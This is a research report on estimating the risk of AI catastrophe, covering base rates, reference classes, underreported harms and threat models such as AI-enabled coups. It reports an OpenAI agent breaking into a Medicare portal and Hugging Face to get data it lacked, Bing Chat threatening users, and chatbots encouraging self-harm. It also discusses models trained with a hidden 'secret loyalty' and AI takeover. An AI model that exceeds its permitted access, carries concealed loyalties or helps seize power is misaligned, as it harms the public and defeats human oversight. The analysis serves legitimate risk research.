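He sorts the causes of human catastrophes and animal extinctions into three groups:

- natural events that are large from the start, such as changes in climate
- new organisms that copy themselves and are well adapted, such as pathogens and invasive species
- coordinated groups of humans in search of resources, land or power

A cause with global effects has to begin at a global scale or reach it somehow, for example through replication or coordination. An engineered pathogen clearly spreads by replication. Steinhardt thinks AI has properties of both replicating and coordinated causes. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, developers can train AI systems to coordinate, and such systems may seek power. AI could also put people out of work and so cause political turmoil, which has preceded many famines and epidemics.

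This method's weakness is that it starts from catastrophes and works backwards. Pathogens cause some of the worst disasters, but most pathogens never come close to causing one, and a list of disasters cannot show what fraction do. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without killing millions of people. Steinhardt partly addresses this weakness by explaining why most predators do not wipe out their prey. The prey evolve defences, and predators starve when prey become scarce. A predator is much more dangerous if its prey have never met anything like it and it has other food. Humans have not evolved defences against AI, which meets the first condition, but today's AI depends on people to run power stations and make chips, so it does not yet meet the second.

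Steinhardt personally expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. The 5% comes from the historical record, so two thirds of his 15% total comes from his judgment about AI. He also lists reasons for a lower figure, including the harmless record of other technologies and the help AI might give against famine.

Analysts could also count catastrophes per doubling of the world economy instead of per year. The economy doubled as many times between 1900 and the present as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so if catastrophes came at a steady rate per doubling, they should be far more frequent now than they used to be. Steinhardt does not see this in his data, though he has not analysed it closely. The choice matters for AI because a forecaster who counts per year assumes that a year of rapid technological change is no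 more dangerous than any other.

### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates can differ enormously. An advanced AI system, for example, is a new technology, but some people might also use it as a weapon, and if it became more capable than humans, its arrival might resemble that of a more capable species. No rule of probability determines which of these classes is the right one, a difficulty philosophers call the *reference class problem*.

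Freitas-Groff worked out what each would imply about how likely superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across most intellectual work, would be to cause human extinction. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and dependent on many subjective choices. The weapons row below covers only part of a broader class of known extinction threats, with the yearly rates multiplied by 50.

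| Reference class | Chance of extinction within 50 years | What the figures rest on |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | 0.6% to 6.3% | Past inventions that could have seemed threatening |
| Weapons | 0.003% to 0.06% | Published estimates for biological attacks and nuclear war |
| Arrivals of more capable species | 0% to 67% | Animal species lost after humans or invasive mammals arrived |

The highest figure, 67%, is more than 20,000 times the lowest one above zero, 0.003%. Each row also hides further choices.

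For inventions, Freitas-Groff starts with a standard prior (the Jeffreys prior) that treats extinction and survival as equally likely. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance of extinction from the next one is 1/(2n + 2). Nine broad categories of invention give 5%, while a longer list of about 80 separate inventions gives 0.6%. The estimate changes only because the analyst has divided the same history more finely. The nine categories provide little evidence on their own, because even if each had carried a 40% chance of extinction, there would still have been a 1% chance of surviving them all. Freitas-Groff expects these figures to be too high, because they ignore everything else people know about how hard humanity is to kill.

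The weapons figures are low partly because they extrapolate from attacks that killed few people. It is very difficult to kill all 8 billion people by accident or in an ordinary war. Freitas-Groff thinks estimates based on the wider class of known threats probably understate the danger from AGI, which could pursue goals and adapt when something went wrong. This may be true, but it is an argument about how AGI could cause harm, and the record of known threats can't be used to quantify it.

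The choice of reference class changes the estimate most for species extinctions. About half of large-animal species died out shortly after humans arrived, so if humans are the only member of the class, the rate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have wiped out no species. The average rate is about 6% across all eight, and 0.1% across some 450 species of primate. Early humans took thousands of years to do this damage, so an AI that worked at their pace would cause almost no extinctions in 50 years. The high figures assume that it would go through the equivalent of human history much faster.

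Freitas-Groff also tried using past AI incidents, very few of which have killed anyone, to estimate the chance of one that kills everyone. The estimate ranges from zero to about 1 in 10,000 a year, depending on which curve an analyst fits to the deaths, and none of the curves passed a test of fit.

Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The average depends heavily on the method used. The weighted arithmetic mean of the 50-year figures is about 4%, while the weighted geometric mean is about 0.03%, over 100 times lower.

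Critics of the method complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that supports its view and the argument makes no progress. Freitas-Groff finds this objection informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, for example, has to rely heavily on the comparison with humans and other animals, and can then defend that comparison. This is useful, but much less useful than the 2% a year in Steinhardt's data seemed to be.

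### Is AI too different to compare?

Some people would reject all of these classes because nothing in history was like a machine more intelligent than its makers. In *But AI is Different*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, AgentMa (2026) criticises this argument. Whatever comparison a sceptic offers, AgentMa says, people reply that a sufficiently advanced AI would be different, and they describe the imagined system so vaguely that it can differ in whatever way they need. AgentMa argues that no observation can refute such a claim, and that this is why people who know the same facts give probabilities of catastrophe as far apart as 1% and 50%.

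AgentMa's main argument in the essay is that if people cannot explain events that have already happened, they should do even worse at predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone. Scholars have full archives on the end of slavery and plenty of data on the internet, yet they still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output.

A reader called Vivek S replied the same day that some questions have no relevant history. The spread of earlier technologies is a good guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI, but a poor guide to whether AI will eventually do all human intellectual work, because electricity and television, unlike AI, never had a clear way of doing so. Vivek S sees no good alternative to conceptual reasoning about whether powerful AI could take control from humans, while accepting that such reasoning often goes wrong.

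In a comment on the Substack version of *But AI is Different*, an account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent adds that AgentMa's argument applies equally to people who are confident that AI is like something else. This seems right, because anyone who puts two events in one class is claiming that they share the causes that matter, and historians dispute those causes. Steinhardt, for instance, follows the leading theory that climate change helped start the Black Death, but mentions another in which Mongol armies spread it. A forecaster who asks what AI has in common with the Black Death needs to know which theory is correct.

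AgentMa's objection to claims that nothing could refute is stronger. But evidence can support or undermine the claim that "AI is different" if the person making it names a specific difference and says what they would expect to see if it were real. One of the essay's own examples is that current systems show no sign of speeding up their own development. METR's estimate that AI use accounts for most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against this, although METR calls the figure very uncertain.

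### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Every catastrophe on Steinhardt's list left survivors who could write about it. Nobody would survive human extinction to record it, so people will always observe that it hasn't happened, whether the risk was high or low.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the past looks safer than it was because only survivors can study it. Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given period, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 still have intelligent life. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, therefore have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as disasters become less survivable,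 and if nobody ever survives, no inhabited planet has an eruption in its past.

The argument applies mainly when scientists use traces on Earth to estimate the frequency of natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Astronomers can avoid much of the problem by looking beyond Earth, for example by counting nearby stars to estimate the chance of a close encounter with one. Ćirković and colleagues criticise a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Nobody would be here to make that argument if they had been destroyed.

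The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues against the claim that these unobservable histories bias estimates of risk in the way survivorship bias would. A calculation with the same planets shows why one might doubt the bias. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet with no eruption on record want to know whether their region is dangerous, where the chance of an eruption was 50%, or safe, where it was 1%. Out of 1,000 dangerous planets, 500 have inhabitants and no eruption on record. Out of 1,000 safe planets, 990 do. If the two kinds of region were equally likely to begin with, the safe one is now about twice as likely as the dangerous one. The chance of surviving an eruption does not affect this result, because it matters only on planets that had one.

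The ratio of two to one takes into account that 991 of the safe planets have inhabitants, compared with only 550 of the dangerous ones. The shadow seems to reappear if the inhabitants leave this out and consider only how often inhabited planets have a clean record. That rate is 91% for the dangerous planets and 99.9% for the safe ones, so a clean record hardly distinguishes them.

The dispute therefore depends on whether people can treat their own survival as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that they can, even though they could never have observed the alternative. A prisoner who is still alive after 50 marksmen have fired could not have observed being dead, but has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

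Even if Thomas is right, a clean record supports no stronger claim of safety than the zero-event bound, and no record can show how often extinctions occur. Some researchers have looked for evidence that avoids the dispute. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, uses the ages of planets. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed relatively late. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

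No comparable method exists for AI, which is too recent to have left traces in deep history. The anthropic shadow is also irrelevant to most of the harms that forecasters worry about, because it depends on few or no people surviving. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than 7 billion people who could record it.

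## Harms that happen without being recorded as AI harms

An empty record can mean that a harm has not happened, or that it has happened but nobody has recorded it as an AI harm. People may miss the harm altogether, or record it without recording AI's part in it. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, everyone would notice the pandemic, but scientists might never learn that AI had contributed. They still disagree about how COVID-19 began.

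An empty record is weaker evidence of safety when some events go unrecorded. In the earlier Bayesian example, a 50% chance of a recorded disaster meant that an empty record lowered the analyst's estimate of danger from 20% to 11%. If people recognised only one such disaster in ten, the estimate would fall only to 19%. The rule of three must also be adjusted for missed events. If people record a tenth of events, its upper bound on the hazard rate is ten times as high.

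### How incident databases collect cases

The two best-known public databases of AI harm both depend mainly on the press. Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, send in reports, mostly news articles, and editors decide whether each describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that 123 named people had supplied 84% of the AIID's nearly 5,900 submissions.

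The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the roughly 1,000 AI-related events it finds. They label an event an incident if it led to harm and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm, and discard the rest. The monitor gathers articles about an event for four days, so a later article may appear as a separate event.

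The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD monitor counted 435 in January 2026 alone, its highest monthly figure up to then. By November, the OECD had counted about 19,000 incidents and hazards in total.

Neither series shows how fast harm is growing, because the counts also rise when people use AI more or report more. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them came from Kosovo, a country of under two million people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that reports of fake election videos had prompted the editor to search older local coverage. That search by one person produced about a tenth of the new entries, and similar searches elsewhere would probably find many more.

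Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to appear in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record that survives, and pass that record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definitions. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, 1.6% would get through all six.

Press coverage favours events that are sudden, easy to see and clearly due to AI. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) notes that the AI Incident Database over-represents cases that grab attention or fit a current public debate. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) says that news reports are likely to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, about half of reported incidents involve tools that generate video, voices or images. This may be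 partly because a journalist can show readers a fake video. A biased credit-scoring model might do more damage but may go unreported because each applicant sees only a refusal.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how much the databases miss for one kind of harm. They looked at conversations in which an American sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. To estimate the real number, the researchers combined data on how many Americans use chatbots with two figures from OpenAI: the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15%), and how often its models respond badly to these users. They estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

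The estimate counts bad responses, not injuries, and assumes that other chatbots and their users behave like ChatGPT and its users. If it is even roughly right, the database is a poor measure of both the total and the trend. Matching entries rose sixfold, while estimated bad responses rose by about two thirds. The share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33% because newer models responded better.

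### Concealment and late disclosure

In 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill with salmonella. Health officials blamed restaurant workers' poor hygiene, and the outbreak was recorded as food poisoning rather than an attack. A year later the leader of a nearby religious commune accused some of his followers of causing it on purpose, and a criminal investigation proved him right.

People who use AI to commit crimes have reason to hide it. Attackers do not disclose their methods and most failed attacks go unreported, so Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. A developer can look for misuse of its own service, as Anthropic did with Claude, but it has no logs when someone runs a downloadable model on their own computer.

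Harm can also stay hidden because the company responsible has not noticed it or has not told anyone. In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research medical spending. When the agent could not get some of the data, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

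| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

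*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI found it by reviewing billions of past agent runs. It began the review after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so the Medicare breach came to light largely because of a more conspicuous one. OpenAI said the further delay before it sent its email was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*.

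The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor. For 97 days, anyone counting AI breaches of Australian government websites would have missed this one. If the files had been more sensitive, OpenAI might have reported the breach sooner once it knew, but that would not necessarily have helped anyone discover it.

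Companies can choose what to disclose. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. It has to leave out privately held companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

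Surveys reveal some AI incidents that companies do not publish. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey found that 8% of the organisations they surveyed reported an AI incident in 2025. If the same rate held across just 10,000 organisations, 800 would have had an incident, more than twice the number the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide that year. Many of these incidents were probably minor, and mandatory reporting laws so far cover few of them.

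### Missing attribution, delay and diffusion

Some harms are widely known, but AI's role in them goes unrecorded. The standard public catalogue of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), identifies each flaw and the products it affects. An entry may credit whoever found the flaw, but it need not mention whether AI helped them, and it does not describe how criminals later used the flaw. If AI doubled the number of flaws that criminals exploited, security agencies' lists of exploited flaws would get longer without showing that AI was the cause.

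The FBI's figures on AI fraud have a similar gap because they count only complaints that mention AI. A victim who still believes a cloned voice was real has no reason to mention AI. A victim might also blame AI for the work of a skilled human impersonator.

Records can also arrive years late. Maryland police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, allegedly because of a mistaken lead from facial recognition software, and the AI Incident Database added the case in 2026. That harm was immediate, but some take decades to appear. Britain's asbestos imports peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, yet mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, was still killing about 2,500 people a year there in the 2010s. If growing up with chatbots had a similarly delayed effect on children, almost none of it would have appeared in the four years since ChatGPT's release.

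Other harms are spread too thinly to form an incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as dependence on chatbots rarely produce a reportable event. Hoffmann gives the examples of students who rely too much on AI and of AI companions that damage people's relationships.

A harm of this kind can be large in total and still hard to see in national statistics. About 49,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States. If chatbots raised that number by 1%, about 490 more people would die each year, but the increase would be hard to notice because the total has changed by more than 1,000 in several recent years. A decrease of 490 deaths due to chatbots would be just as hard to notice.

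*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a much larger diffuse harm. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI took over these roles one by one, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want, even if nobody planned this and no AI system rebelled. Each step could look like a sensible improvement, such as a cheaper service or a faster decision, so there might never be an incident to report.

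This is a prediction, and critics can reply that people would still have votes and property, and could use AI to defend their interests. Analysts could look for early signs, such as a fall in workers' share of national income or in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Both shares also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so neither alone would show whether the prediction is right.

### The vanishing baseline

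Researchers measure AI's effects by comparing people who use it with similar people who do not, which gets harder as AI spreads. If half the pupils in a school use AI, researchers can usually find similar pupils in the other half. If 99% use it, the remaining 1% are probably unusual in other ways, such as their parents' income or beliefs. Once everyone uses it, researchers can only compare them with people from before AI, when many other things were different too.

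Trials that measure *uplift*, how much more people achieve with AI than with the other tools available, already face this problem. A typical trial compares volunteers who can use AI with volunteers who have only the internet. But Google has built Gemini AI into its search engine, so the second group gets some help from AI unless the researchers block it. That help would shrink the measured difference between the groups even if AI were still as helpful to an attacker as before.

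People may also stop reporting AI's role once it seems normal, just as few would now report that a fraud involved a telephone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, predicts that individual incidents will be reported less as AI becomes routine. Growing public interest in AI has the opposite effect. The paper treats underreporting as the much larger effect, but this is a suspicion that nobody has tested by measurement.

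Researchers can keep a baseline if they collect data before a technology reaches everyone. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, which let economists compare students who had access with students who did not have it yet. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this comparison and found that Facebook's arrival made students' mental health worse. AI companies could make similar studies possible by releasing new features in randomly chosen places first.

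### When prevention works

When prevention succeeds, there is also no harm to record. Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits and could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated.

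Italy and Russia did much less than the United States or Britain to repair their computer systems for Y2K, but they also had few serious failures. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin take this as evidence that much of the repair work was unnecessary. Defenders of the work reply that such countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that vendors had already repaired for customers elsewhere.

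At least some of the danger was real. Systems failed when engineers set their clocks forward in tests, and in early 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. As a result, over 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and nobody noticed for months. The repairs therefore probably prevented some failures, and some of the money was probably wasted, but the comparison between countries cannot show how bad things would have been without any repairs.

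Safeguards on AI models also make the record hard to interpret. If they stopped every would-be attacker, there would be no attacks on record, but this would be evidence only about the danger with safeguards in place, so a company could not rely on it to justify removing them. The empty record would not show that the safeguards were needed, either. Counts of blocked attempts help a little, but they also rise when a company puts more effort into detection.

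### What a claim of hidden harm must predict

Because harm can go unrecorded in so many ways, someone convinced that AI is dangerous could attribute an absence of reports to attackers hiding and still treat a large number of reports as proof of the danger. AgentMa objects to this kind of claim in the debate over whether AI is different, because no observation could count against it.

The objection is right that a missing record is not evidence of harm. In the Bayesian example, poor detection kept the analyst's estimate close to 20%, but nothing raised it above 20%. A higher estimate would need other evidence.

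The amount of harm that can go unnoticed is also limited. About three million people die each year in the United States, so an extra 100,000 deaths in a year would raise the total by about 3%, and statisticians would notice even if they did not know the cause. Anyone who claims that AI is already causing deaths on that scale without being identified as the cause has to explain why total deaths have not risen, or which other deaths fell at the same time.

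A testable claim specifies who suffers the harm, what exposes them to it, what counts as a case and over what period. Mengesha and colleagues build their questions from these four parts. They advise analysts to give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The claim should also identify what keeps cases out of the record, other data in which the harm would appear, and a result that would count against it. For example, "Chatbots are quietly harming teenagers" is too vague to test, but an analyst could predict that teenagers randomly assigned to give up companion chatbots for a month will report less loneliness than those who keep them. If they do not, that would count against the claim.

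Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of unrecorded cases by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose one database has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear in both. The first database contains half of the second's incidents, so if the lists are independent, it probably contains about half of all incidents, which makes the total about 200. Together the databases list 140, so about 60 are missing. The AIID and the OECD monitor are not independent, because they rely on many of the same news reports. This makes their overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The method also cannot count harms that had no chance of reaching the press.

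If AI agents commit breaches that nobody notices, a search of past runs should find some. OpenAI's search found the Medicare breach, which supports the idea that such breaches happen, but it cannot show how common they are at other companies. If outside reviewers searched a similar number of comparable runs at several other companies and found none, widespread hidden breaches would become much less likely.

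## How to describe a harm that has not happened yet

To study a harm that is not on record, analysts need an account of how it could happen. A *threat model* describes the mechanism by which an actor or system could cause a given harm. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) defines the term similarly, as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. In Bales's threat model, AI causes several separate harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, which worsen one another until they add up to a catastrophe. Before a space mission, NASA looks for failures that are plausible enough to explore or prevent, without trying to prove that any of them will occur, and Bales takes the same approach to AI.

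People often mistake other kinds of statement for threat models. The examples below all concern a ruler who uses robots to stay in power.

| Kind of statement | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A ruler replaces soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order with robots that would not, and so no longer needs the army's consent | How likely this is |
| Scenario | In 2034 the president of Norland, an invented country, loses an election and orders 4,000 robots to stop the new parliament from meeting | Whether other versions are more likely |
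| Forecast | There is a 1% chance that a ruler will do this somewhere by 2040 | How it would happen |
| Analogy | Some rulers in Renaissance Italy relied on foreign mercenaries instead of armed citizens | Whether robots resemble mercenaries in the ways that matter |
| Proof of possibility | In a test, robots obey an order to block the doors of a parliament | Whether any ruler would want to do this, or get away with it |

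A *scenario* is one fully specified sequence of events that fits a threat model. Its details can all be wrong even if the threat model is right. For example, the president of Norland might lose a court case instead of an election, or use drones instead of robots. A scenario cannot be more likely than the threat model it fits, although extra detail often makes it more convincing.

An analogy is most useful when the analyst also lists where it fails. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) pairs each AI risk with a historical precedent and discusses the similarities and differences. Chin also objects to the term "threat model" because it suggests that somebody intends the harm, which is not true of some AI risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead, partly because "threat modelling"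 already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. In this report, a threat model can describe a harm that nobody intends, and a *risk model* is a threat model with probabilities and losses attached to its steps.

Many threat models hold only under certain assumptions. Bales assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, that change will be slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent will pursue a goal without limit. A reader who rejects any of these assumptions can reject the conclusion without disputing the reasoning. Bales also leaves out most of AI's benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks, to focus on futures that go badly. Readers therefore cannot use this kind of threat model to judge whether AI will do more harm than good.

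### Start with what has prevented the harm

An analyst could begin with something AI can do and look for people it might hurt. If a harm has never happened, it often helps to begin by asking why not:

1. Name the harm precisely enough that people could agree on whether it had happened.
2. Find out what has prevented it so far.
3. Ask which AI capability would remove that protection, and which other protections would remain.
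4. Specify the actor, the steps, the target and the loss.
5. Say what people would observe first if the account were right, and what would refute it.

The record can help with the second step even if it contains no case of the harm. If a protection has been preventing the harm, similar but smaller harms should be more common where that protection is weaker. For example, someone who thinks slow bank transfers prevent large frauds should expect more fraud in countries where banks pay out instantly. If there is no such difference, the analyst has probably identified the wrong protection, and a threat model in which AI removes that protection is weak.

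In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin examines mechanisms, actors, incentives and vulnerabilities, and adds a short story to each threat model so that readers picture the same risk. Martin gives each scenario two scores out of ten, one for its likelihood and one for its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Martin acknowledges that the scores rest on intuition, so the mechanisms are more useful.

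Martin's work drew on a 2019 survey that asked researchers to divide the risk from AI among five scenarios and "Other". The median researcher gave "Other" 20%. If experts think the standard list leaves out this much of the risk, analysts need a way to search for threat models outside it.

### Working forward and working backward

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have long used *probabilistic risk assessment*, which traces the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely and severe each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to AI. Each sequence starts from a property of the AI system, which may be a capability, specialised knowledge or access to a resource such as the internet. This property creates a hazard, which passes through intermediate steps until it reaches something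 people depend on, such as a power grid. The analyst also records what carries or enlarges the risk between steps, such as many hospitals adopting the same flawed model.

In *forward chaining*, an analyst starts from the system and works out what could follow. Given voice imitation, the analyst soon thinks of a fake call from a grandson, and might then think of a fake order in a general's voice. The usual tool is an event tree, which branches at each point where things could go differently. In *backward chaining*, the analyst starts from the harm and works out what would have to be true for it to occur. The usual tool is a fault tree, which breaks a failure down into the conditions that would produce it and shows whether all of them are necessary or any one is enough.

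Working forward can uncover harms that nobody had listed, but it produces too many branches to follow. A system with 20 relevant properties has 190 pairs of properties and 1,140 groups of three, and any of these combinations might be dangerous. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest examining pairs, but for larger groups they rely mostly on threats that people have already described or can think up. Working backward requires the analyst to think of the harm first, but it wastes less effort because every branch leads to a harm that matters. It also shows which conditions a forward analysis has skipped. For example, the false order in a general's voice causes no coup unless soldiers act on it and nobody calls the general back to check.

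One of the framework's tools, *bottleneck analysis*, is similar to asking what has prevented a harm so far. The analyst raises one property of a system or its surroundings to the highest level it could plausibly reach, holds everything else fixed, and looks for harms that become possible. This works well when a single obstacle blocks a harm. When there are two obstacles and either is enough to block the harm, removing only one changes nothing, and the analyst may conclude that neither matters. Examining pairs of properties partly solves this problem.

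Wisakanto and colleagues also distinguish harms in which an AI system fails at its task from harms in which it succeeds at something people do not want. Tests of accuracy and reliability are designed to find failures, so they would not flag a robot army that obeyed a would-be dictator exactly.

The framework deliberately covers many threats in moderate detail, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for a developer who has to review a whole system, but a threat model that people may act on needs more detailed analysis.

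### Seizing power without soldiers or officials

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a threat model with three steps: humanity develops superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and the AI seizes power for that group. The paper compares this with the better-known threat model of AI takeover, in which the AI has its own goals and seizes power for itself. The three-step outline is too brief to test, so each step needs to be described in more detail.

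The harm is that a small group takes control of a country illegally and keeps it. In a military coup, officers do this suddenly. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the limits on their own power one at a time, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan (AXRP podcast, episode 46), Tom Davidson gives Venezuela as the clearest case of an executive coup. It had been a democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

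Plotters need many other people, any of whom can object, leak the plans or leave, and this has prevented such a takeover in most democracies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators rely on others. Large projects of any kind have depended on large workforces in the same way. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million.

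A tenth of an army can carry out a coup even if most of the other soldiers would prefer the old government. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which explains military coups as attempts to convince every soldier that all the others have already accepted the new regime. Plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have won. They may also call the senior commanders to a meeting, declare that everybody present supports the coup, and wait for someone to object. If nobody does, each commander concludes that resistance is hopeless.

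People who seize power also need cooperation afterward. In one case in Ghana, Davidson says, the military took power but governed so badly and became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers controlled the buildings, but they needed people throughout society to keep the country running.

AI would therefore have to replace both soldiers and officials. Robots or drones that obey one person could do the soldiers' work, and AI systems could process permits, taxes and arrests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that automated administration removes human discretion from government. A ruler who automated only the army might end up like the officers in Ghana, and one who automated only the administration would still have to persuade the soldiers. Bottleneck analysis could miss this case.

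The protection can disappear without anyone planning a coup, through purchases that could each be reasonable on their own. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that AI systems are faster and perhaps cheaper than human operators, and that it would be irresponsible not to use them.

Past coups are a poor guide to the risk of a coup by an army that cannot refuse orders. Suppose 30 mature democracies have each gone 50 years without a successful military coup. By the rule of three, those 1,500 country-years give an upper bound of 0.2% per country per year on the chance of a successful coup. But in all those years, the armies were made up of people who could refuse orders. The record contains no years with an army that could not, so the rule of three gives no bound for that case. The history of coups is still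 useful for showing what the protection was and how it worked.

The steps depend on who the actor is. Davidson thinks a head of state could act almost entirely in the open. In one scenario, tension with China leads the United States to automate its forces quickly, and the president insists that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, as the chain of command requires. Critics object that this would make a coup possible, but the president has enough support to overrule them. Later, when protesters gather, the president can use drones to disperse them, an order human soldiers might have refused. The president then ignores one legal limit after another, until it becomes clear that nobody can enforce them. Davidson is not confident that the text of the US Constitution would forbid such an army, since it was not written with robots in mind.

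An AI company's leaders would have to work in secret. They would need to train a *secret loyalty* into their models, so that the models appeared to serve their users while furthering the leaders' aims. The military would also have to adopt those models or weapons that the models designed. The company would start with one advantage, since it has its best models before anyone else does.

The harm is hard to measure in deaths or property damage. If the drones only sent people home, there might be no deaths and little damage, so the coup would not count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. But millions of people would lose the ability to remove or restrain their government, perhaps permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power is not yet a catastrophe, and that a threat model has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of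 correction fail. Here both happen because the ruler does not need people's work or consent. That gives the ruler less reason to treat them well and makes strikes and mutinies ineffective.

If the account is right, the early signs should be mundane, such as procurement contracts that put military AI under a single office's control and laws that do not require it to refuse illegal orders. A later sign would be a government that kept functioning normally through a mass resignation or strike. The account would be less plausible if autonomous forces needed large human crews for repairs and supplies, if different agencies controlled them independently, or if the systems reliably refused unlawful orders in tests that their operators could not rig.

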